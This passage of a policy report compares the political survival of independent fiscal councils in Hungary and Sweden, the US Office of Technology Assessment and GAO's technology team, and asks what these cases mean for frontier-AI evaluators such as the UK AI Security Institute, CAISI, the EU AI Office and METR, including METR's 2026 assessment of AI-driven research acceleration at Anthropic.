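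The law required the council to publish a baseline, forecast the effects of the budget and estimate what other bills would cost. Public bodies had two weeks to supply any data the council asked for, including confidential data. IMF staff advised Hungary to give the council enough money for this mandate, according to the blog post *The latest edition to Fiscal Responsibility Laws* (2009). AP's *Head of Hungary's diluted Fiscal Council resigns* puts the council's staff at "several dozen analysts". When members of parliament proposed some 1,400 amendments to the 2010 budget, the analysts picked out about 300 and estimated their effects in three days. Most of them broke a rule against adding to the deficit.

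On paper the members were well protected. They served non-renewable terms longer than two parliaments, and Parliament could remove them only for cause. Canada's budget officer had none of these protections at the time.

### What the council published

The council criticised both governments it worked under. The Socialist government proposed to stop regular reporting of state-owned companies' losses, but withdrew its support after the council protested. Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, won a two-thirds majority in 2010, then revived the proposal and passed it.

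However, the council was closer to the Socialists on the most disputed figure at the time, the 2010 deficit. The Socialists had set a target of 3.8 per cent of GDP, while Fidesz said the true figure could be 7 or 8 per cent. In September 2009 the council found nothing in the central government's plans that endangered the target. In March 2010 it expected an overrun of 0.4 per cent of GDP, which it thought the government could offset. D&T's *Fiscal Council* (2010) reported that, as late as August, the council's analysts believed strict control would be enough to meet the target.

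Orbán's government submitted its first full budget, for 2011, at the start of November. MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010) reported the council's verdict on November 8. The council said the government had not shown in enough detail how it got from its economic assumptions to its main figures, and that its spending on public-sector wages did not fall as those assumptions implied. The council still expected the deficit to fall, but it called the projections for the following years grossly optimistic because the government expected too much growth from a new flat income tax. It also objected that the government had not clearly explained how it would use the assets it was taking over from private pension funds.

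A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding to a tiny fraction of what it had requested. The heads of the Swedish, British and Dutch fiscal councils protested in a letter to the *Financial Times* on December 6, and more than 700 Hungarian academics and public figures signed a petition. The government responded by proposing to disband the council's office, change its membership and narrow its mandate, and Parliament agreed before the end of the year. Kopits formally resigned effective February 8, citing an "evident cessation of trust" in him.

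### The government's reasons

Kopits says the official argument was that closing the office would save money. *Minefield*, a document the Hungarian economy ministry issued on January 4, 2011, put the council's budget at almost one billion forints. The ministry also said it had had to close a gap of 500 billion forints in the 2010 budget, about 500 times that amount.

The ministry's stronger complaint was that the council had failed at its job. The ministry said the Socialists had hidden "landmines" in the 2010 budget, that the deficit would have reached 7 per cent of GDP without emergency measures, and that the council had overlooked the danger. This complaint has some merit, because in August 2010 the council expected an overrun of about 70 billion forints, and the government then found more than 300 billion in further taxes and savings, although some of that paid for new costs such as flood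 damage.

But the ministry's own paper shows that the IMF, Hungary's central bank and the European Commission had made much the same judgement as the council. The ministry also admits in it that the new government's first estimate of the gap, 250 to 280 billion forints, was too low. An error that so many forecasters shared is a reason to review a council's methods, as the OECD recommends for all such bodies, but a poor reason to dismiss its analysts without replacing them.

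### A veto without a staff

The replacement council also had three members. The president of Hungary appointed the chair, who served part-time and without pay. The governor of the central bank and the president of the State Audit Office held the other two seats by virtue of their main jobs. Fidesz had recently filled the presidencies of the country and the Audit Office with its own members of parliament, and Kopits questioned the new chair's independence because of his close ties to the party. The council no longer had analysts. It gave a broad opinion on the budget and did not examine other bills. The economist Wren-Lewis (2012) wrote in *Uncertain times in Hungary* that the government had "effectively abolished" the original council.

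Yet the constitution that Fidesz adopted in 2011 gave the new council a power that the old one had lacked, by requiring its consent for Parliament to pass a budget. *Újabb ütést vitt be a Tisza* (Tóbiás, 2026) reports an explanation by Gábor Horváth, the council's current president, that this "veto" covered only the formal debt rule and did not let the council weigh economic or tax policy. The rule required public debt to fall as a share of GDP. A fall of 0.1 percentage points could be enough, according to the Hungarian Fiscal Council's *Report on the execution of the year 2024 action plan* (2025).

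Such a test depends heavily on the growth forecast. Suppose debt is 74.6 per cent of GDP and the government plans to borrow another 3.7 per cent of GDP. If GDP grows by 5.4 per cent in cash terms, the debt ratio falls to about 74.5 per cent and the budget passes the test. If it grows by 3.4 per cent, the ratio rises to about 75.8 per cent and the budget fails. A council that cannot produce its own forecast has little basis for rejecting the government's.

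The 2026 budget shows how little the veto could prevent. In May 2025 the council warned that the growth assumptions were too optimistic, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's Fiscal Council raises red flag over government 2026 draft budget plans* (2025), but the council raised no fundamental objection. Orbán's government then announced new spending before the 2026 election, which it lost. By August 2026 the new government had cut the growth forecast from 4.1 to 2 per cent and raised the deficit target from 3.7 to 7.5 per cent of GDP. bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian government unveils amendments to 2026 budget* (2026) reports that the new government expected the debt ratio to rise by almost three points.

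The replacement council became more useful over time. Its opinion on the 2026 budget ran to 28 pages, and it openly criticised the pre-election spending. *First Glance*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, relied on the council's estimate of the savings Hungary needed to comply with EU rules. But the council achieved this by publishing analysis, which does not require a veto. An AI evaluation office that could block a model's release on one formal ground, but had nobody to test the model, would share the council's weakness.

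Whoever appoints the holders of a veto can also use it against political opponents. In July 2026 the new governing party, Tisza, used its own two-thirds majority to end the council's veto and the terms of several senior officials. Racz (2026), in *A second round in the power fight between Tisza and Fidesz*, interprets the changes as ending a period of "dual power". Fidesz politicians called them a concentration of power. The finance minister also proposed giving the council its own line in Parliament's budget, which might make its funding more secure. In October the council, now purely advisory, found nothing to object to in the new government's first annual budget.

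### Sweden and Venezuela

Sweden's Fiscal Policy Council came under attack in the same weeks as Hungary's. A centre-right government had created it in 2007, and all the opposition parties had voted against it. The Left Party expected it to provide "false scientific clothing" for right-wing policies. The council was a government agency with a secretariat of five. Its members, mostly academics, kept their ordinary jobs while serving.

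Lars Calmfors, the first chair of Sweden's fiscal council, describes its conflict with the government in *The Swedish Fiscal Policy Council* (Calmfors, 2012). The council judged the government's policies favourably on the whole, but in 2009 it argued for more spending to fight the recession. The finance minister, Anders Borg, who had championed the idea of a council, complained that it wanted more stimulus than he did. In autumn 2010 the council published a letter asking for more money and to be overseen by Parliament instead of the government. Borg threatened to cut its resources because of its "wild-grown activities".

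The press criticised Borg, while the IMF and the OECD praised the council's work. In February 2011 Borg changed course and invited the opposition to talks. By April the government, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left had agreed to keep the council and give it slightly more money. It still has six members and five staff.

But the council lost some of its freedom. The agreement made budget discipline the council's main task and gave less weight to some subjects on which it had criticised the government, including public spending to fight recessions. The government also moved control of the council's budget from the chair to an official the government appointed, and barred the council from paying universities to release its members for part of the week. Calmfors was defending his own institution, but he names specific rule changes that would have made a demanding chair's job harder.

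Venezuela's case is much less well documented. Kopits says in one sentence that President Hugo Chávez shut down the legislature's budget office in 2000, after three years of operation. The office had largely copied CBO, so a respected foreign design was evidently not enough to protect it.

These cases involve four different ways to remove or weaken a council:

| Method | Example | What is left |
|---|---|---|
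| Abolition | Venezuela, 2000, in Kopits's account | Nothing |
| Loss of funds | Hungary, 2010; a threat in Sweden the same year | Legal duties that nobody can carry out |
| Replacement of members | Hungary, 2010–11 | The name, under different people |
| Narrowing of mandate | Hungary, 2010; more mildly, Sweden, 2011 | A body with fewer occasions to object |

Abolition is the easiest method to notice. The Hungarian government used the other three together and could still say that the country had a fiscal council. A narrower mandate is the hardest to judge from outside, because there can be good reasons for it. Calmfors accepts that there was a case for giving the Swedish council fewer tasks. He was suspicious because the government demoted the subjects it had found uncomfortable while adding a new one, the distribution of welfare, at the opposition's request.

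### Why the Swedish council survived

Calmfors attributes such conflicts to governments' changing incentives. A government gains credibility by creating a watchdog, but once the watchdog criticises it, the government gains by restraining it. This explains why Borg turned against his own council, but not why he stopped opposing it.

Legal protection does not explain why Sweden's council survived and Hungary's did not, because Hungary's had more. Its members had nine-year terms set by statute, while the Swedish members served three-year terms at a body under the ministry they were evaluating. Age also explains little. The Swedish council was about three years old and the Hungarian one not quite two, but Venezuela's office closed at three. Both European councils had allies abroad. Calmfors, who chaired the Swedish council, was one of three people who signed the letter defending Hungary's, a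 month after his own minister had threatened the Swedish council.

The clearest difference is that Fidesz could pass any law and amend the constitution on its own, while Sweden's government could not rely on a majority and in 2011 faced a likely parliamentary defeat over its planned tax cuts. Foreign support mattered in Hungary only where law backed it. Fidesz also tried to oust the governor of the central bank, but failed because the European Central Bank objected that this would breach an EU treaty. No such treaty protected fiscal councils, and the EU's rules on them were still in draft.

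The order in which each council came into conflict with the parties probably mattered too. Sweden's clashed first with the government that had created it, so the parties that had voted against it found its reports useful. In the lecture *Sweden's approach to responsible fiscal policy* (Calmfors, 2025), Calmfors said "we were lucky" to have had this conflict, which established the council's credibility, and that every party now supports the council. CBO had similar luck when it criticised President Carter's proposals. The Hungarian council had also annoyed the Socialists, but it had in effect contradicted Fidesz on the 2010 deficit, and its first critical report on a Fidesz budget came only weeks before its removal. If a legislative AI evaluation office's early findings all suited the majority that founded it, the next majority could easily see the office as partisan, however accurate those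 findings were.

Kopits writes that a new council must show its purpose immediately, because "cement dries quickly", and must prove its impartiality over at least two electoral cycles. His own council started work a year before its full mandate took effect and still ran out of time. He also thinks a council should grow out of broad domestic agreement rather than a commitment to foreign lenders. Hungary's began partly as such a commitment. He had taken the unanimous vote for its members in 2009 as a sign of broad agreement, but in hindsight it showed only that nobody objected to the three candidates.

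Most councils would also be easy to weaken by cutting their funding. The European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) found that the median body had 6.5 staff and a budget of about €900,000, and that very few countries protected their council's funding by law. Malta links its council's funding to inflation, Latvia requires enough money for a set amount of work, and Portugal allows cuts only in exceptional circumstances that the government can justify. Such rules make it harder for a minister to punish a council quietly through the annual budget, as Borg threatened to do, but they would not have stopped Fidesz, which had the votes to repeal them.

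## The US Office of Technology Assessment and its partial successor

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the closest precedent for a technical staff working inside a legislature. It advised Congress for more than two decades on subjects from nuclear waste to genetic engineering. Congress closed it in 1995, even though leading supporters of the closure admitted that it did good work. Hungary's governing party, by contrast, took away the staff of the country's fiscal council after the council criticised the party's first budget.

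Congress passed the law creating OTA in 1972, two years before it created CBO, and for a similar reason. Committees had to approve large scientific programmes but got most of their expert advice from the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett's 1963 complaint that committees often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money". Some members thought that the Congressional Research Service or the congressional auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could do the job more cheaply, an argument that OTA's opponents made again in 1995.

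### How the office worked

A board of six senators and six representatives governed OTA, with three members of each party from each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could end the appointment early. CBO's director, by contrast, is appointed by leaders who normally come from the majority party.

Only a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could start a full assessment. A chair could do so on behalf of the committee's senior minority member, but an ordinary member of Congress could get only a briefing or a shorter paper.

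*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes how OTA produced a report. Staff asked committees what they needed, and often suggested topics themselves. Once the board approved a proposal, a core team of about three people ran the study, and outside contractors did much of the research. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, trade unions and consumer groups usually met three times to criticise the work. As many as 100 outsiders might review a draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, but the director and the board received an account of the main objections and OTA's answers. A report took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000.

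OTA's reports set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, but did not recommend one. *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player* (Reppert, 1988) reports that George Brown, a Democrat on the board, wanted OTA to be able to name the best option. OTA never did so, and both sides in a debate often quoted the same report.

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, and contractors brought the total to about 200. OTA published about 750 documents, including background papers, case studies and workshop records as well as full assessments.

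The law obliged executive departments to give OTA the information it asked for. The board could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which required support from both parties. The law did not limit subpoenas to government bodies, so on paper the board could demand a company's records, a power CBO lacks.

### Early trouble and recovery

The evenly divided board did not keep party politics out of OTA. In 1977 its first director, Emilio Daddario, announced his resignation. Norman (1977), in *O.T.A. Caught in Partisan Crossfire*, recounts how a *New York Times* columnist then accused the board's chair, Democratic senator Edward Kennedy, of forcing Daddario out so he could take over the office. Marjorie Holt, the board's Republican vice chair, resigned within a week, complaining that Kennedy and his allies dominated it. Most of the senators on the board had their own aides in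 OTA. Congress gave OTA $1.6 million less than it had requested for the following year.

Norman thought Kennedy had so much influence partly because he was the most active member. Another senator left the board that summer because he had no time for it. Equal numbers of seats offer little protection if one member does most of the work and several have placed their own staff in the office.

OTA also struggled to decide what kind of work to do. Members complained that it produced too many short analyses under Daddario, and that it neglected committees in favour of long-range studies under his successor, Russell Peterson. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman describes how the office recovered. The board stopped involving itself in hiring and in choosing advisory panels, and John Gibbons, a physicist who became director in 1979, prioritised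 staying out of partisan fights.

### The missile-defence paper

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. OTA hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to examine whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could stop the missiles. His paper, published in April 1984, concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation".

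In June the Pentagon asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper, citing what it called numerous errors. Gibbons sent the paper and the criticisms to three outside experts: a retired air force general, a former senior Pentagon official and the physicist Charles Townes. They advised him not to withdraw it, and he did not.

Warner considered all three reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence, and Townes had publicly opposed the programme. Heritage itself had published a paper in favour of space weapons that year. Warner's stronger complaint was about procedure. Carter's study was a background paper, so it did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, just $300 below the director's limit for spending without asking the board. No government department had formally cleared it for classified material. OTA relied on careful review for its reputation, but it released this study, one of its most controversial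 findings, with less review than usual. Many readers still took it for OTA's official verdict.

By 1988, Peter Sharfman, who had managed the work at OTA, said that even the Pentagon's missile-defence office would agree with the main findings. He was defending his own project, but OTA had kept its reputation, and even Warner thought its quality control was, on the whole, as careful as CBO's.

The dispute also showed that, as in Canada, a legal right to information did not guarantee that officials would hand it over. A memo released by the CIA, *Requests from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for Briefing and Publications*, records that the agency refused OTA access for its missile-defence work and that Sharfman did not accept the refusal.

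### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of the House in 1994 for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut government spending and Congress's own staff. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reported that by March 1995 Connie Mack, the Republican chair of the Senate subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, planned to end OTA's funding. The House voted to move OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million, but the Senate's appropriations committee thought this would harm the research service. According to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), the Senate then voted 54 to 45 to set aside an amendment to save OTA. OTA closed on September 29. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists in law but has no money or staff.

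Sternberg's report, *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*, notes that the bill that left out OTA also set CBO's funding. Any explanation of why OTA closed should therefore also explain why CBO survived.

Graves and Schuman (2020) consider symbolism the main reason for closing OTA in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*. The new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to eliminate an agency in Congress to give Republicans moral authority for deeper cuts in the executive branch. A Heritage representative told a House committee that OTA did "good work and useful work" but should close for this reason. Supporters replied that OTA saved more than it cost. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on its board, credited one study with saving $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration. These savings did not answer the case for closing OTA, because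 a symbolic cut did not have to save money overall.

Symbolism explains why Republicans wanted to close an agency, but not why they chose OTA. CBO was almost as small:

| Agency | Main users in Congress | Staff in 1994 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Committees that oversee federal programmes | 4,572 | 3,677 in 1996 |
| Congressional Research Service | All members and committees | 835 | 729 in 1996 |
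| CBO | Committees, whose bills need cost estimates | 218 | 235 in 2015 |
| OTA | Committee leaders and its own board | About 200 | Closed in 1995 |

Another explanation is that OTA was too slow. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that its reports came out after Congress had written the laws they could have influenced. OTA's last director, Roger Herdman, admitted that this sometimes happened but said that staff gave interim reports and testimony when committees asked (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*). The complaint was reasonable, since an 18-month study takes up most of a two-year Congress. But CBO's estimates can be late too, and Congress still needs them to apply its budget rules, whereas members could vote on any bill without an OTA report.

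Perceived partisanship is a weaker explanation. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) attributes the closure to "a political grudge", and some Republicans did resent the missile-defence work. But the Republican senator Orrin Hatch, who had asked the Senate Ethics Committee to look into Carter's paper, helped introduce an amendment to save OTA in 1995. Another Republican, Ted Stevens, also defended the office, having warned in 1984 that such disputes could destroy it. Both men had served on OTA's board and seen how it worked. The Democrat Harry Reid called OTA "a luxury" and supported closing it. CBO had angered presidents of both parties without losing its funding. The suspicion of bias may still have mattered to Republicans who had never dealt with OTA.

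Mack and others also argued that OTA duplicated work that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do, but officials at both agencies disagreed. GAO's head told the Los Angeles Times that his staff lacked the expertise for most of OTA's high-technology reports (*Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP*, 1995).

Goldman blames a lack of demand, arguing that OTA earned trust but that too few members ever used it. She was writing for the Federation of American Scientists, which supports a bipartisan effort to recreate the office. Her argument seems hard to reconcile with OTA's workload. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) reports that it served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees each year, and OTA received more requests than it could accept. But these requests came through committee leaders, while every member could vote on its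 funding. Gibbons, when he was President Clinton's science adviser, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one". Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so the Republicans who took over its committees in 1995 had never had the authority to order an assessment there themselves.

CBO also works mainly for committees, but its compulsory cost estimates reach members whether or not they asked for them. The Congressional Research Service has no compulsory role, but any member can ask it a question. OTA had no required role in lawmaking and no service open to every member. *Closing OTA* (Blair, 2013) also lists the lack of a mission built into an established congressional process among the causes of OTA's closure.

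This is probably the best explanation of why Republicans chose OTA once they had decided to close an agency. But it rests on a comparison of only a few agencies, and CBO had another advantage in 1995 because the majority had promised to cut spending and needed someone to estimate the savings.

Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues instead that OTA might have survived if it had been less neutral and won one party's loyalty. But OTA would have had to choose the right party, and for most of its existence the party most likely to protect it was the Democrats, who lost control of both chambers of Congress in 1994.

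### GAO's technology team

In 2001 Congress began to rebuild some of what it had lost by closing OTA. It told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment, and GAO produced a study of biometrics for border security. Outside reviewers thought GAO had done "a very good job" but doubted that an audit organisation had the right culture for this work. Auditors usually compare a programme with its rules and goals, while technology assessors have to consider possible future effects and policies that nobody has adopted. GAO published 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020, about as many as OTA used to complete in a year.

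In January 2019 GAO brought this work together in a new Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, reported in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023) that the team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 129 in 2022 and 157 in August 2023. The team produced 46 assessments and short explainers in its first few years.

The team is now larger than OTA's permanent staff ever was, but it also audits federal science programmes, writes engineering guides and develops new tools for auditors. When Graves and Schuman examined it, a little less than half of its resources went to technology assessment. As of 2020, its authority to carry out technology assessments came from instructions in committee reports rather than from a statute. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than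 nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. Graves estimated that an equivalent of OTA would now cost close to $100 million a year.

The team has assessed uses of AI in medicine, such as drug development and diagnosis, and has written several reports on generative AI. One, published in April 2025, examined its effects on people and the environment. GAO found it difficult to reach definite conclusions, partly because developers do not disclose some key technical information.

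Two months later, a House committee approved a bill that would have cut GAO's budget by $396.5 million, or nearly 49 per cent. A statement by the R Street Institute and other think tanks warned that most committees would lose GAO's help with their investigations. The bill would also have stopped GAO from enforcing the 1974 impoundment law, so the technology team was probably not the target. Congress instead passed a funding act in November 2025 that kept GAO's budget at about its previous level. A technology team inside a large auditor is harder to close as a symbolic gesture than a separate office, but it can lose funding because of disputes about the auditor's other work.

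### The German and British offices

Several European parliaments copied or adapted OTA's model, and some of their offices outlasted OTA. Germany's opened in 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract to parliament, and members from all the parliamentary groups oversee its programme. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with money from outside donors. Parliament later took over its funding and made it permanent in 2001. It is best known for briefing notes of a few pages, which any member can use without going through a committee. Oversight by all the groups in Germany and the short notes in Britain may have given these offices broader support than OTA had, but neither country offers as direct a comparison as the one between OTA and CBO.

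### Assessing a technology and testing a model

The 1972 law prohibits OTA from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. For his missile-defence paper, Carter drew on technical information from government researchers, including briefings during a three-day visit to a weapons laboratory, and worked out what the proposed systems would have to do. He did not test any lasers. This approach suited his question because the weapons did not yet exist and physics limited what they could achieve.

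A senator who wants to know how AI may change hospital staffing, and which policies might help, needs the same kind of study. But finding out whether a particular model can help an amateur make a weapon requires testing the model, in addition to convening expert panels and reviewing published papers. The test has to be repeated when the developer releases a new version.

If Congress restored OTA's funding without changing the law, the ban on test facilities would still apply. Lawyers might disagree about whether the ban covers a computer running an AI model. The law lets OTA hire outside organisations, so it could pay them to do the testing. Otherwise, its staff would have to rely on results from developers and from the evaluators who already have access to the developers' models.

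## Who evaluates frontier AI now, and for whom

If a legislature's technology office could not run its own tests, it would depend on evaluators who already have access to frontier models. The most important include the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the European Commission's AI Office and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR is private, the others belong to the executive, and none of them works for a legislature.

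| Evaluator | Who runs it | How it gets access | Who controls publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | UK science department | Agreements with developers | The institute and its department | UK taxpayers |
| CAISI | US Commerce Department | Agreements, or models anyone can download | The department | US taxpayers |
| AI Office | European Commission | Legal powers, backed by fines | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | EU budget |
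| METR | Its own board | Agreements with developers | METR, but a developer may be able to require redactions | Donors, while developers supply free use of models |

### The UK institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. It is a research organisation within the science department, according to the web page for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Ministers can therefore change its work without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

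The AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Other parts of the government use the results. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study on defending public-sector networks, cites the institute's findings on how quickly models are improving at cyber tasks.

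The government gave the institute's forerunner, a taskforce, an initial £100 million, whereas the OBR gets £6.37 million a year. The institute also needed an exemption from normal civil-service pay, which is far below what developers offer. In 2025 it advertised senior research jobs at up to £145,000, about half of which was a "technical talent allowance". It has recruited senior staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A parliament that wanted its own testers would probably need a similar exemption, and rules on any shares that recruits still held in their former employers.

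Developers give the institute access voluntarily. They have some reason to, because its staff may find dangerous flaws before criminals do. But a developer can release a model without the institute's report, whereas the Treasury needs the OBR's forecast to present a Budget. The institute therefore has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, which could make it reluctant to publish findings that embarrass them.

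MPs can invite the institute's staff to give evidence, but the staff are civil servants, who appear before committees on behalf of their ministers. The OBR's leaders speak for themselves, and MPs can veto their appointment. MPs have no comparable veto over the institute's leaders and cannot order the institute to test a model.

### The US centre

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and changed its mission without a vote in Congress. He made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also wanted it to examine foreign models and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Protecting American companies from foreign rules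 is advocacy, which is hard to reconcile with testing their models impartially.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It did not need the company's permission, because anyone can download the models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on performance, cost and security, and Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well have been right, but they suited the administration's policy, and Congress had no testers of its own to check them.

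Congress funds the centre and can question its officials. But the mission Lutnick set for it in 2025 did not include reporting test results to Congress. Members have since introduced bills that would create new federal evaluators.

### The European Commission's legal powers

The European Commission can compel a developer to cooperate. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. In either case, it can request access through a technical interface or to the source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

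A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Canada's budget officer, by contrast, can only report an uncooperative department to Parliament.

The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could examine a model that a developer uses only internally. The Commission also needs people who can test models, and METR already gives its AI Office technical assistance.

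The European Parliament helped write the AI Act, but it has no right to the results of individual evaluations. The Commission must report to it periodically on how the law is working and must protect companies' confidential information. Members can question commissioners but would depend on the Commission's account of what its testers found.

### Private evaluators

METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for use. It also works with the UK institute and belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency. METR lists no legislature among its partners. In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), it says it expects its research to feed into companies' risk management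 and governments' tracking of risks.

Developers decide how much METR can see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a workspace. METR publishes its own findings, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive material. The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 also pledged to work with outside evaluators or auditors. These promises to the president and the public give Congress no right to see the evaluators' findings.

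Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from Anthropic. Accenture, a consultancy, also evaluates Anthropic's models, but its independence is less clear-cut. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, while CBO asked Congress for $76.3 million for 2027. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence in the technology.

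Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a developer) should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

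Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers tried to reach its internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A successful attack could give developers a reason to share less, as the breach at CBO did for federal agencies.

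### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI models now help researchers build the next generation of models. If this speeds up progress, legislators will have less time to react to each advance, and some of the evidence will come from unreleased models. METR studied this at Anthropic in the summer and autumn of 2026.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but thought the evidence in the report did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right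 to leave it out.

METR's later investigation went much further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

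Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether a model has succeeded. Part of the evidence came from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number:

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
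|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old speed, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it previously made in about 23 months. At 1.1 times, the figure would be 13 months, and at 2.9 times, about 35. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of method. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well.

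METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this highly uncertain. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the share. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

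Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

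Anthropic's reason is plausible, because publishing its methods could speed up the AI race that worries many people. But the secrecy also protects its business, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the material was dangerous to publish. METR had also agreed to redactions in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, but Lucas Sato of METR said those redactions did not affect its conclusions. In the Anthropic case, readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned of this problem in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies' safety claims when there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

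METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

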